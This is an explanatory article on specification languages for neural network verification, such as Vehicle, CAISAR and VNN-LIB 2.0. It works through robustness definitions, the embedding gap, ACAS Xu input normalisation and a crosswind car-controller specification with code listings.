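# Specification languages for neural networks: writing a property once for training, verification and proof

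## Why should a network's property be written only once?

A specification language for neural networks is a formal language for stating what a trained network must do, precisely enough that a program can check it. Three kinds of software need the resulting text, called a specification: one that trains the network, one that checks the trained network, and one in which engineers prove that a larger system containing the network is safe. Each reads a different format, so people usually write the same property three times by hand. Languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR, both from 2022, are attempts to replace those copies with a single specification.

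Mathematically, a neural network is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^m\to\mathbb{R}^n$. It takes a list of $m$ numbers (a vector) and returns a list of $n$ numbers. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, $m$ is 784, one brightness value per pixel. If the network sorts pictures into ten classes, $n$ is 10, one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network computes these scores from the input using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

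A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights. It runs the network on example data and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the wanted ones. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. This only works if the loss has a slope to follow, so a true-or-false verdict can't serve as the loss.

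The standard first example of a property is local robustness, which means that a small change to an input causes only a small change to the output:

$$\forall x.\ \ \|\hat{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon \implies \|f(\hat{x})-f(x)\|\le\delta$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a known input, such as a particular photograph. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed at the input, $\delta$ is the largest change tolerated at the output, and the double bars denote distance. The formula covers every $x$ near the photograph, and almost none of those inputs appear in any dataset. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn such a property from data alone, so somebody has to write it down. The formula also describes only vectors, and connecting it with the things they represent is a separate difficulty called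 the embedding gap.

### Three tools and three texts

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network robust. For each example, the program searches nearby inputs for one on which the network does especially badly, and trains on that input instead. The property then exists only as Python code, partly in the search procedure and partly in the loss.

A verifier, such as Marabou, takes the finished network together with a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ on its outputs. It tries to decide whether $P(x)$ implies $Q(f(x))$ for every $x$. To do so it looks for a counterexample, an $x$ for which $P(x)$ holds and $Q(f(x))$ fails, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Most verifiers read two files. One contains the network in ONNX, the common file format for trained networks. The other contains the question, or query, in VNN-LIB, the standard low-level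 query language, which an annual competition called VNN-COMP also uses. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and the first output should stay ahead of the second for all inputs within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0.2). In the original VNN-LIB the core of the query looks like this:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.4))
(assert (<= X0 0.6))
(assert (>= X1 0.1))
(assert (<= X1 0.3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

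The last line describes the failure, not the wish. If the verifier reports that no input satisfies all five lines, the property holds.

Finally, people use proof assistants such as Agda, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL to write mathematical proofs, and the machine checks every step. Here the network is one function among others, and its property is a lemma in a proof about, for example, a car. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) shows how the formats differ with the example of a car controller that must keep a certain combination of its inputs and output below 1.25 in absolute value. This is one short statement in Agda, but it becomes two separate lists of inequalities for Marabou, because the value can be too high or too low.

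No tool compares these texts. If the training script uses an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and the query an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, or if the two measure distance differently, everything still runs without an error message. The only assurance that they mean the same thing is the judgement of the person who wrote them. Cordeiro and colleagues draw training and verification as parallel pipelines, each with its own version of the property, and connect the two versions with a dotted line because nobody has established the connection. Daggitt and colleagues proposed that engineers write the specification once, in a human-readable form, and let a compiler translate it for each tool. They also wanted a single copy of the network, the ONNX file, because a second copy inside the proof assistant would soon become outdated as the network was trained further.

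### How the copies come apart

Robustness is among the simplest properties that anyone verifies, and it already has several meanings. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, went through the main training methods and asked which logical property each one implicitly aims at. They arrived at four. In each case the condition must hold for all $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat{x}$:

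- **Classification robustness**: the correct class keeps the highest score. Data augmentation, which adds slightly altered copies of the training examples with the same label, aims at this.
- **Standard robustness**: $\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|\le\delta$, the formula given earlier. Casadio and colleagues read adversarial training as aiming at this one.
- **Lipschitz robustness**: $\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|\le L\,\|x-\hat{x}\|$, so that the permitted change in the output shrinks with the change in the input.
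- **Strong classification robustness**: the score of the correct class stays above a fixed value $\eta$. This version comes from DL2, a method that translates logical formulas into losses. "Has the highest score" is not a differentiable condition, so DL2 cannot use classification robustness itself.

Some of these imply others. A network that is Lipschitz robust with constant $L$ is also standard robust with $\delta=\varepsilon L$, but the converse does not hold. If the scores are probabilities and $\eta$ is above 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness. Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Suppose a network classifies a blurred digit as a 7 with 51% confidence. A perturbation that lowers this to 49% may change the answer to 9, which violates classification robustness even though the output has barely changed. A perturbation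 that raises it to 91% leaves the answer the same, so classification robustness holds even though the output has changed greatly.

Casadio and colleagues then tested what happens when the property used in training differs from the one the verifier checks. They used two ten-class image datasets, Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) and a reduced set of German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained a small baseline network with the ordinary loss alone and three more small networks, each with an added penalty for violating a different property. Marabou then checked three properties on 200 test images, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. No network satisfied the Lipschitz property on any image. The table gives the percentage of images on which each of the other two properties held, with clothing first and traffic signs second.

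| Property checked | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

An engineer who trains for strong classification robustness and then verifies standard robustness gains almost nothing. The reverse mismatch also helps little. Training for standard robustness raises the share of images with proven strong classification robustness only from 1.5% to 2.0% on clothing and from 0.5% to 3.0% on traffic signs. To verify standard robustness, Casadio and colleagues advise training for Lipschitz robustness, which is stronger. Random testing would not have exposed the problem. When they tested randomly sampled altered images instead of using the verifier Marabou, standard robustness scored 100% and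 strong classification robustness more than 98%.

One limitation of these results is that the networks Marabou checked had only 30 neurons in their hidden layer, far fewer than networks in practical use. The settings also favour the Lipschitz column. With $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Lipschitz training requires the output to move by no more than 1, while the standard property allows 10, so some of the gain may come from the tighter limit and not from a better definition. The link from strong to ordinary classification robustness also assumes that scores are probabilities. These networks instead cut scores off at −100 and 100, because Marabou could not handle the usual conversion to probabilities. This mismatch may partly explain the poor results in the second column, which would make it another case of an assumption that held for the property on paper but not for the network tested.

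The same work describes a smaller discrepancy that is perhaps closer to what goes wrong in practice. Some losses compare the network's output near $\hat{x}$ with its output at $\hat{x}$, while others compare it with the true label, and both are treated as measures of robustness. The second kind penalizes even a network that is perfectly stable around a picture if it is wrong about the picture, so it mixes robustness with accuracy.

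These results show that the choice of definition matters a great deal, and that two people can both say "robust" and mean incompatible things. They don't measure how often real projects confuse these definitions. Several of the researchers, including Daggitt, Kokke and Komendantskaya, later built Vehicle, so they had a stake in the answer.

### What the original VNN-LIB cannot express

Most verifiers accept VNN-LIB, but version 1.0 is unsuitable as the single source for training, verification and proof. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both Vehicle and CAISAR, list the reasons.

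A query can mention only one network, so it cannot state that a compressed network behaves like the original. It also cannot compare two runs of the same network, which rules out properties such as monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output). People worked around the limit by merging several networks into one ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that the verifier can no longer reuse its analysis of one copy for the other. A query also cannot set conditions on neurons inside the network.

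The writer must also negate the property, because engineers think in universal statements ("for every nearby picture, the answer stays the same"), but a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. With ten classes, "the correct class has the highest score" becomes "at least one of the nine others scores as high or higher". If the writer forgets this step or confuses an "and" with an "or", the file is still valid, and the verifier will return an answer about a different property.

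VNN-LIB 1.0 specifications are also long, because the format has no tensors, the grids of numbers in which programmers normally store images, and no way to define a condition once and refer to it by name. The writer must give a lower and an upper bound for every pixel separately. For a small image, the robustness formula grows from one line of mathematics to what Cordeiro and colleagues call "a couple of thousand lines". Nobody checks such a file by reading it. In practice people generate it with a script, so the script becomes the real specification, written in a language with no agreed meaning.

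Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB also had no defined grammar and no semantics, that is, no rule that assigns to each query the exact mathematical problem it stands for. Verifier developers each wrote their own parser, and the parsers differed in which queries they accepted as valid. It was also impossible to prove that a tool reads or writes VNN-LIB correctly.

The last fault on the list is that VNN-LIB cannot refer to a dataset. Nobody can define mathematically which vectors are pictures of traffic signs, so specifications usually approximate the set by small regions around the examples in a dataset. In VNN-LIB, each example then needs its own file, and a dataset can have anything from thousands to hundreds of millions of entries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 2,763 specification files for 467 networks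 in the main track alone.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

The VNN-LIB developers released version 2.0 in December 2025. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a formal grammar, a formal semantics and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. A query now begins by declaring its networks, with the type and shape of every input and output, and only then states its conditions. Monotonicity for a network with one input and one output comes out as follows (without the line that gives the version):

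```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The phrase `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the verifier can apply its findings about one copy to the other. `isomorphic-to` covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Networks may have several inputs and outputs, and a declaration can expose a hidden layer by name.

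Defining the semantics of VNN-LIB was difficult because a query refers to a network in another file, and that file's format, ONNX, has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues solved this with an interface called a network theory, which lists what any network format must supply: number types, tensors, models, and the mathematical function that each model computes. They define VNN-LIB relative to that list, so a new ONNX release changes only the supplied part, not the query language. A query is then precisely the question of whether, for the given networks, some input makes all the assertions true. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, which checks that it is internally consistent. The types let whoever writes a query specify whether the verifier may treat the network's rounded arithmetic as exact, which affects how far the result can be trusted.

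Version 2.0 removes the limit to one network and the ban on hidden neurons, and it defines the semantics that were missing. Its assertions still contain no quantifiers, so the writer has to negate universal statements by hand, as the last line of the example shows. It also still lacks reusable definitions and datasets. Tensors now exist, but an assertion can only refer to them one element at a time, so a query about an image is as long as before. Version 2.0 is a much better language for a compiler to produce, but hardly more pleasant to write by hand.

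Adoption of version 2.0 is under way but uneven. At VNN-COMP in July 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions. Four of the six in the extended track came only in 2.0, and two of those four concerned pairs of related aircraft-collision networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back to 1.0 for unsupported constructs. Support varied among the thirteen entrants. PyRAT's developers say they extended it to the new features, including several networks and several inputs. Agate, an early prototype, reads 2.0 but could not yet parse strict inequalities, and SobolBox accepts only 1.0. Five tools, including PyRAT and the winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark, though this does not mean they solved them all. A sixth, CORA, entered two of the four available only in 2.0. Marabou, the first verifier that Vehicle supported, did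 not take part.

The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year. For the transition, a Python package from VNN-LIB can convert new queries to the format that earlier competitions used. The project also runs a searchable database of verifiers. Each conforming tool has a `supports` command that lists what it can handle, and the database records the output.

### Languages above the verifiers

The idea of a more readable layer on top predates VNN-LIB 2.0. Wen Kokke and colleagues explored one form of it in 2020 with refinement types. A refinement type is an ordinary type with an added logical condition, such as "a number between 0 and 1", which the compiler checks automatically. Robustness can be written this way because it restricts which outputs may accompany which inputs. The property is then part of the program instead of a separate file.

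In 2021 David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer published DNNV, a framework that translates one property into the input formats of many verifiers. Its language, DNNP, builds on Python, which makes it familiar to people who train networks. Cordeiro and colleagues criticize DNNP for lacking strong typing, so it does not catch a mismatched shape or quantity before the verifier runs.

Vehicle and CAISAR followed a year later. Daggitt and colleagues came to the problem from proof assistants, and the first version of Vehicle compiled a specification into Marabou queries and Agda code. They said that training should use the same specification too, and the compiler later gained that ability. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, started from the large number of verifiers. By their count, more than twenty had appeared in under five years, each with its own formats and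 strengths. They adopted WhyML, the language of the existing program-verification platform Why3, and CAISAR rewrites each property for whichever verifier the user selects. When the target is Marabou, CAISAR performs the negation itself. It doesn't generate training losses, so users still write the training objective separately.

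## What separates a property of the problem from a property of the network's inputs?

A verifier checks statements about vectors of numbers only, whatever language the property was first written in. The people who can judge whether a property is right describe the task in terms of the problem, such as the distance to another aircraft or a yes-or-no answer on an insurance form. Ordinary code around the network converts between the two. A proof about the vectors applies to real aircraft only if someone has accounted for that conversion.

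In a 2025 paper on Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues describe the situation in general terms. A program needs some function $\mathcal{H}:\mathcal{P}\to\mathcal{R}$ that nobody knows how to write by hand. The problem space $\mathcal{P}$ contains the possible inputs as people describe them, and the result space $\mathcal{R}$ contains the possible answers, also in meaningful terms. A network cannot take these objects directly, only vectors, and it learns best when the numbers in them all lie on a similar scale. Programmers therefore write an embedding function $e:\mathcal{P}\to\mathbb{R}^m$, which turns an object into a vector, and an unembedding function $u:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathcal{R}$, which turns the network's output into an answer. Training then looks for a network $f$ such that

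$$u\circ f\circ e\approx\mathcal{H}$$

The small circle means that the function on the right acts first, so the left side takes an object $p$ to $u(f(e(p)))$. The input space is $\mathbb{R}^m$.

The rest of the program, $s$, is the ordinary code that uses the answers. The completed program is $s(u\circ f\circ e)$. $s$ takes a whole function as its argument, rather than a single answer, because it may call the network many times. For example, a car's control loop calls the network at every step.

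### Three lemmas

What people finally want to prove is a system property $\Psi$ of the completed program, for example that the car stays on the road. A direct proof would have to deal with the physics of the car and the weights of the network at once. Daggitt and colleagues split the work by adding two intermediate properties. The solution property $\Phi$ describes what the network and its embedding functions must do together, in the terms of the problem. The network property $\Xi$ describes what the bare network must do to its vectors. Three lemmas connect them:

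$$\text{System lemma:}\quad \forall h.\ \Phi(h)\Rightarrow\Psi(s(h))$$

$$\text{Linking lemma:}\quad \forall g.\ \Xi(g)\Rightarrow\Phi(u\circ g\circ e)$$

$$\text{Network lemma:}\quad \Xi(f)$$

The trained network $f$ satisfies $\Xi$ by the network lemma, so setting $g=f$ in the linking lemma gives $\Phi(u\circ f\circ e)$. Setting $h=u\circ f\circ e$ in the system lemma then gives $\Psi(s(u\circ f\circ e))$, the desired result.

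Only the network lemma depends on the trained network. If engineers retrain the network, they have to check $\Xi$ again, but the other two proofs remain valid. They can prove the system lemma before any network exists, since it holds for every function $h$ that satisfies $\Phi$, including one written by hand.

$\Xi$ must be sufficient for $\Phi$ but need not be equivalent to it. If $\Xi$ is stronger than $\Phi$ requires, the reasoning is still valid, but a network for which $\Phi$ holds may fail $\Xi$, and then the argument cannot be used to prove $\Phi$.

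### Why the linking lemma falls between the tools

For the system lemma, choosing $\Phi$ takes expertise in the problem, but people have decades of experience in breaking down proofs about ordinary software, and proof assistants suit this work well. Specialised verifiers are a better choice for the network lemma. Daggitt and colleagues put the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant at a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers handle properties of networks with up to millions of neurons.

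To see what the linking lemma demands, suppose that $\Phi$ has a common form: for every object $p$ that satisfies a condition $A$, the answer satisfies a condition $B$. Suppose also that $\Xi$ has the usual form for verifiers: $P(x)$ implies $Q(g(x))$ for every $x$. Two facts are then enough:

$$A(p)\Rightarrow P(e(p))\quad\text{for every } p\in\mathcal{P}$$

$$Q(y)\Rightarrow B(u(y))\quad\text{for every } y\in\mathbb{R}^n$$

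If $p$ satisfies $A$, then its vector $e(p)$ satisfies $P$. A network with property $\Xi$ therefore gives an output that satisfies $Q$, and $u$ turns this output into an answer that satisfies $B$.

Neither fact involves any weights, but a verifier cannot check either one because its queries are limited to the network's own numbers. The object $p$ may be partly discrete, and $e$ and $u$ may contain any computation, such as resizing a photograph or looking up a value in a table.

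A proof assistant can represent both the objects and the code, but $\Xi$ itself is the obstacle. Somebody would have to write $P$ and $Q$ by hand and reason about them, with perhaps tens of thousands of inputs that individually have no meaning to guide the proof. This also makes it difficult to find a suitable $\Xi$, so Daggitt and colleagues argue that a program should derive it automatically from $\Phi$, $e$ and $u$. They call the lack of a practical method here the embedding gap. Before this analysis, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Vehicle Tutorial* for specifications over the problem space rather than the input space.

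Not everyone uses the term "embedding gap" in the same way. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) apply it to a narrower problem, which is that programs often transform a network's inputs at run time and the specification does not record the transformation. They present CAISAR as bridging that gap because its users can write the transformation into the specification. Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap. Their definition also includes the route to a proof about the whole program, which may explain most of the disagreement, though each team is also describing its own tool.

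### One aircraft property in two sets of numbers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the 45 networks that implement part of it are the oldest benchmark in the field. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

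The tutorial CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* works through two of the ten properties proposed by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Property $\phi_1$ concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft:

$$\rho\ge 55947.691\ \wedge\ v_{own}\ge 1145\ \wedge\ v_{int}\le 60\ \implies\ \text{COC}\le 1500$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance, the two $v$s are the speeds, and COC is the score for "clear of conflict". The network chooses the advice with the lowest score, so the property rules out a very high score for "clear of conflict" when there is little danger. Other advice could still score lower and be chosen instead.

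In the terms used above, $\phi_1$ is a solution property $\Phi$, and the networks never receive these figures. Before training, the developers subtracted a mean from each measurement and divided the result by a range. The documentation of the network file format on GitHub explains that new inputs need the same treatment, and that multiplying a raw output by its range and adding its mean restores the original scale. This gives simple formulas for the embedding functions:

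$$e_i(p)=\frac{p_i-\text{mean}_i}{\text{range}_i}\qquad\qquad u_j(y)=\text{range}\cdot y_j+\text{mean}$$

The header of an ACAS Xu network file, in a copy hosted by auro.re, lists a mean of 19791.091 and a range of 60261 for the distance. The threshold in $\phi_1$ therefore becomes

$$\frac{55947.691-19791.091}{60261}=\frac{36156.6}{60261}=0.6$$

For the outputs the header lists a mean of about 7.51888 and a range of 373.94992, so the limit of 1500 becomes $(1500-7.51888)/373.94992\approx 3.99113$. The full conversion looks like this:

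| Quantity | In the original units | Subtract | Divide by | At the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| Direction of intruder | −3.141593 to 3.141593 | 0 | 6.283185 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of intruder | −3.141593 to 3.141593 | 0 | 6.283185 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |
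| COC score | at most 1,500 | 7.51888 | 373.94992 | at most 3.99113 |

The last column agrees with the bounds in CAISAR's file for $\phi_1$. An aviation expert could discuss the second column but could say little about the last.

The conversion also explains why the distance threshold, 55,947.691, is strangely precise for a safety limit. It corresponds to exactly 0.6 after normalisation, so somebody apparently chose the normalised value and converted it back. The three decimal places probably have no meaning for aircraft.

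The difference in upper limits is more serious. As stated, $\phi_1$ has no maximum distance, but the query limits distance to 0.67986, which corresponds to 60,760, the maximum in the network file. Proving the query therefore does not establish the property for an intruder at 70,000. That intruder satisfies $A$ but its vector does not satisfy $P$, so the first of the two facts behind the linking lemma fails. The limit is reasonable because it marks the edge of the training data. To repair the argument, engineers can either add the limit to $\Phi$ or prove that the surrounding program never calls the network with a larger distance.

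Some properties need only their inputs converted. One is $\phi_3$, the other property in CAISAR's tutorial, which requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. All five outputs share one mean and one range, so $u$ preserves their order and the output condition is the same in both spaces.

### Why simple arithmetic still needs checking

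For ACAS Xu, the gap is a few subtractions and divisions that software can handle, so one could question whether it needs its own name. Marabou's Python interface has an option that adjusts the network's parameters to absorb the normalisation. The option is off by default, and unless users turn it on, they must normalise the values in their properties themselves. CAISAR can instead add the normalisation steps to the network file, though this makes verification slower.

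Mistakes in $e$ are easy to make, however, and hard to notice. The online tutorial for Vehicle uses $\phi_3$ as its example and defines $e$ inside the specification. Its function divides each measurement by the difference between a stated maximum and minimum. For own speed these are 1200 and 0, so the divisor is 1200, but the network file uses 1100. The property covers own speeds from 980 to 1200. With the file's divisor, these become 0.3 to 0.5, the same bounds as in CAISAR's version. The tutorial's function gives 0.275 to about 0.458. If the tutorial's network uses the file's scaling, those inputs represent speeds from 952.5 to about 1154.

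The tutorial then reports a counterexample with an own speed of 980. The network actually received 0.275, which under the file's scaling means 952.5, a speed to which the property does not apply. The reported counterexample therefore does not show that the network violates the property, though a run with the right divisor might well find a genuine one. The faulty query would also miss real violations at speeds above 1,154.

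No type checker would catch this, since 1200 is as valid a number as 1100. Vehicle checks that vectors have the right length, but the tutorial declares unnormalised and normalised inputs as two names for one type, so even a forgotten call to the normalisation function would pass. Writing $e$ into the specification therefore does not make it correct, but it lets a reader compare the function with the network file, which is harder when somebody has worked the numbers out on paper and kept only the results.

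The problem-space distance and speeds in Vehicle's tutorial are very probably in feet and feet per second, although the comments label them as metres and metres per second. A speed of 1,200 metres per second would be about three and a half times the speed of sound, and 60,760 feet is almost exactly ten nautical miles. The labels do not affect the calculation, but they could mislead the domain expert, who is the reason the specification uses meaningful quantities.

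### Inputs that mean nothing

Within its limits, every normalised distance stands for some real distance. Discrete data lack this convenient feature. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two possible values, Yes and No, which $e$ encodes as 0 and 1. The exact condition on the network's input is

$$x=0\ \vee\ x=1$$

where $\vee$ means "or". The most common practice is to write $0\le x\le 1$ instead. This interval also contains 0.005 and 0.97, which do not stand for any answer.

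The relaxation keeps the proof sound, because both real answers lie in the interval and anything the verifier proves for the whole interval also holds for them. In general, $P$ may admit vectors that $e$ cannot produce, as long as it admits every vector that $e$ produces from an input the property covers.

A counterexample needs more caution. Suppose a very small network computes

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1)+\max(0,\,1-2x)$$

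and its output must be at least 0.9. Both $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ equal 1, so the network behaves correctly for Yes and for No. At $x=0.5$, however, the output is 0. A verifier may return 0.5 as a counterexample, and this is a correct answer to the query, but no real input has the code 0.5. The counterexample is spurious: it refutes $\Xi$ without refuting $\Phi$. Somebody then has to check the two real values separately before knowing whether the property holds.

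When a discrete variable has more than two values, relaxing it to an interval can also include real objects that the property was meant to exclude. If a program encodes cars, buses and bicycles as 0, 1 and 2, a property about cars and bicycles relaxes to the interval from 0 to 2, so a counterexample at 1 describes a bus.

If the range is too small, as with the cap on distance in $\phi_1$, any counterexample within it would be real, but a proof would leave cases out. For safety, this is worse than a spurious counterexample, which prompts someone to investigate, because an incomplete proof looks the same as a complete one.

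Keeping the exact condition avoids spurious counterexamples, but each "or" divides the problem into cases. Ten independent Yes/No inputs give 1,024 cases, and twenty give more than a million. These are worst-case figures, because a verifier may be able to dismiss many combinations together. Still, Cordeiro and colleagues report that each disjunction drastically increases the computation needed for verification, and that the exact encoding scales badly as the number of possible values grows. Some tools, including Marabou according to CAISAR's tutorial, do not accept disjunctions at all, so CAISAR splits such a goal into parts, runs Marabou on each, and combines the results.

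When a network has only a few discrete inputs, running separate queries is practical and gives exact answers. When there are many, people usually accept the interval and the risk of spurious counterexamples. The problem is worse for sentences, because the vectors that represent real text are isolated points in a very large space.

### A car in a crosswind

ACAS Xu illustrates only the lower part of the three-lemma argument, because property $\phi_1$ limits a score and does not by itself imply that two aircraft stay apart. For an example that includes a system property, Daggitt and colleagues adapted a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. They describe it as a toy scenario, small enough to fit in a paper.

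A car travels along a straight road 6 metres wide while a changing wind blows across it. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, with some error. At each step, the controller receives the current and the previous reading and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The controller is the function that a neural network will implement. For any controller $h$, the surrounding program $s$ models the motion as follows:

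$$\begin{aligned}
w_{t+1}&=w_t+d_t\\
z_{t+1}&=z_t+v_t+w_{t+1}\\
r_{t+1}&=z_{t+1}+b_t\\
v_{t+1}&=v_t+h(r_{t+1},\,r_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $w$ is the wind speed, $d$ is the change in wind speed during the step, $z$ is the car's true position, $v$ is its sideways velocity, $r$ is the sensor reading and $b$ is the sensor's error. The wind moves the car before the controller can respond, and the controller never receives the true position or the wind speed.

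The system property $\Psi$ says that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. With the centre line at zero and the edges 3 metres away on either side, this means:

$$\text{if } |d_t|\le 1 \text{ and } |b_t|\le 0.25 \text{ at every step, then } |z_t|\le 3 \text{ at every step}$$

The solution property $\Phi$ mentions neither the wind nor the road. It constrains the controller alone, for a current reading $x$ and a previous reading $y$, both in metres:

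$$\forall x,y.\ \ |x|\le 3.25\ \wedge\ |y|\le 3.25\ \implies\ |h(x,y)+2x-y|<1.25$$

The bound of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error, so it covers every reading the controller can receive while the car is on the road. The expression $2x-y$ equals $x+(x-y)$, which is where the car would be after one more step if it repeated its last movement. The controller's change in velocity, added to this predicted position, must give a result within 1.25 of zero. For example, if the last two readings were 0.5 and then 1 metre, the prediction is 1.5, and the change in velocity must lie between −2.75 and −0.25.

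The embedding function for the car is again a normalisation. It maps readings from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1 by computing $(x+4)/8$, so the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The function $u$ leaves the output unchanged. The output condition takes more work than in $\phi_1$ because it combines the network's output with readings in metres, which the network receives only in normalised form. The person or compiler writing the verifier's query must therefore rewrite the whole inequality in terms of the normalised readings and the network's output, rather than convert each bound separately as in the aircraft table.

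## What can be written in these languages?

In Vehicle, an engineer writes the car's solution property $\Phi$ in metres and puts the embedding function next to it, and the compiler does the rewriting. The text below follows the newest published version, in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026). That version omits the embedding function, so `normalise` comes from the 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues.

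```
type InputVector  = Tensor Real [2]
type OutputVector = Tensor Real [1]

currentSensor  = 0
previousSensor = 1
velocity       = 0

@network
controller : InputVector -> OutputVector

normalise : InputVector -> InputVector
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

safeInput : InputVector -> Bool
safeInput x =
  -3.25 <= x ! currentSensor  <= 3.25 and
  -3.25 <= x ! previousSensor <= 3.25

safeOutput : InputVector -> Bool
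safeOutput x =
  let change = controller (normalise x) ! velocity in
  let predicted = 2 * (x ! currentSensor) - (x ! previousSensor) in
  -1.25 < change + predicted < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

### The car specification, line by line

The first two lines give names to types. `Tensor Real [2]` is the type of lists of two real numbers, and a 28-by-28 greyscale picture would have the type `Tensor Real [28, 28]`. A type that contains a value, such as the 2 here, is called a dependent type. Because the size is part of the type, the compiler can reject a list of three readings before any verifier runs.

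The next three lines name positions, counting from zero. The exclamation mark looks up an element, so `x ! currentSensor` is the first number in `x`.

`@network` declares a function called `controller` and gives its type but not its definition. The user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler, so people can write and type-check the specification before anyone has trained a network. The function must take a tensor of real numbers and return another, so any conversion from other kinds of data has to be written elsewhere in the specification.

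`normalise` is the embedding function $e$. `foreach` builds a new tensor by evaluating the expression at every position `i`, so a reading of 1 metre becomes 0.625. $u$ changes nothing here, so it doesn't need a separate line.

`safeInput` and `safeOutput` are ordinary functions that return true or false. Vehicle needs no brackets around a simple argument, so `controller (normalise x)` means $f(e(x))$. The first `let` names this result `change`. The second computes the car's predicted position from the two readings in metres, and the last line limits the sum of `change` and that position. Both papers write this as a single inequality, which somebody would otherwise have to convert by hand.

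`@property` marks the statement that the network must satisfy. `forall x` covers every pair of real numbers, and the compiler works out the type of `x` from its use in `safeInput`. The arrow `=>` means "implies", while `->` appears only in types.

The 2025 paper uses `Rat`, for rational numbers, where the 2026 paper uses `Real`. This makes little difference for the car, since every constant is rational. `Real` is more accurate in general because some common activation functions, such as the sigmoid, turn rational inputs into irrational outputs.

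Leaving out `normalise` matters more. The 2026 version applies `controller` directly to `x`, so it describes a network that takes inputs in metres. As in the aircraft tutorial, the type checker would not report an error if someone used this specification with a network trained on normalised readings. That network would treat a reading of 0.5 metres as the centre of the road, because normalisation maps zero to 0.5.

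The listing in the 2025 paper has three errors that a compiler should reject. It defines `currentPosition` but then uses `currentSensor`, which is undefined. It also has two type errors: it declares `safeOutput` as a function of the network's output instead of the readings, and it uses `forall` in `normalise` where `foreach` belongs. The Agda code that the paper shows as the compiler's output has none of these errors, so somebody probably retyped the listing for print.

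Functions in Vehicle can also take other functions as arguments. Typical examples are map, which applies a function to every element of a tensor, and fold, which combines the elements into one result. A network is also a function, so an engineer could define "differs by at most 0.125" once for any two functions of the right type and apply it to any pair of networks of that type.

### Two networks that nearly agree, in CAISAR

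CAISAR's users write in WhyML. People have used its platform, Why3, to verify programs as different as robot navigation algorithms and quantum programs. WhyML serves both for writing programs and for stating logical facts about them, and it groups definitions into modules called theories. CAISAR adds theories for vectors, datasets and trained models. Alberti and colleagues use them to state that two networks give nearly the same output. With other variable names, their goal looks like this:

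```
goal nearly_equal:
  let original = Model.read_model "original.onnx" in
  let compressed = Model.read_model "compressed.onnx" in
  let tolerance = (0.125:t) in
  forall v. Vector.has_length v 5 ->
    (forall k. 0 <= k < Vector.length v ->
       0.0 .<= v[k] .<= 1.0) ->
    let a = original @@ v in
    let b = compressed @@ v in
    .- tolerance .<= a[0] .- b[0] .<= tolerance
```

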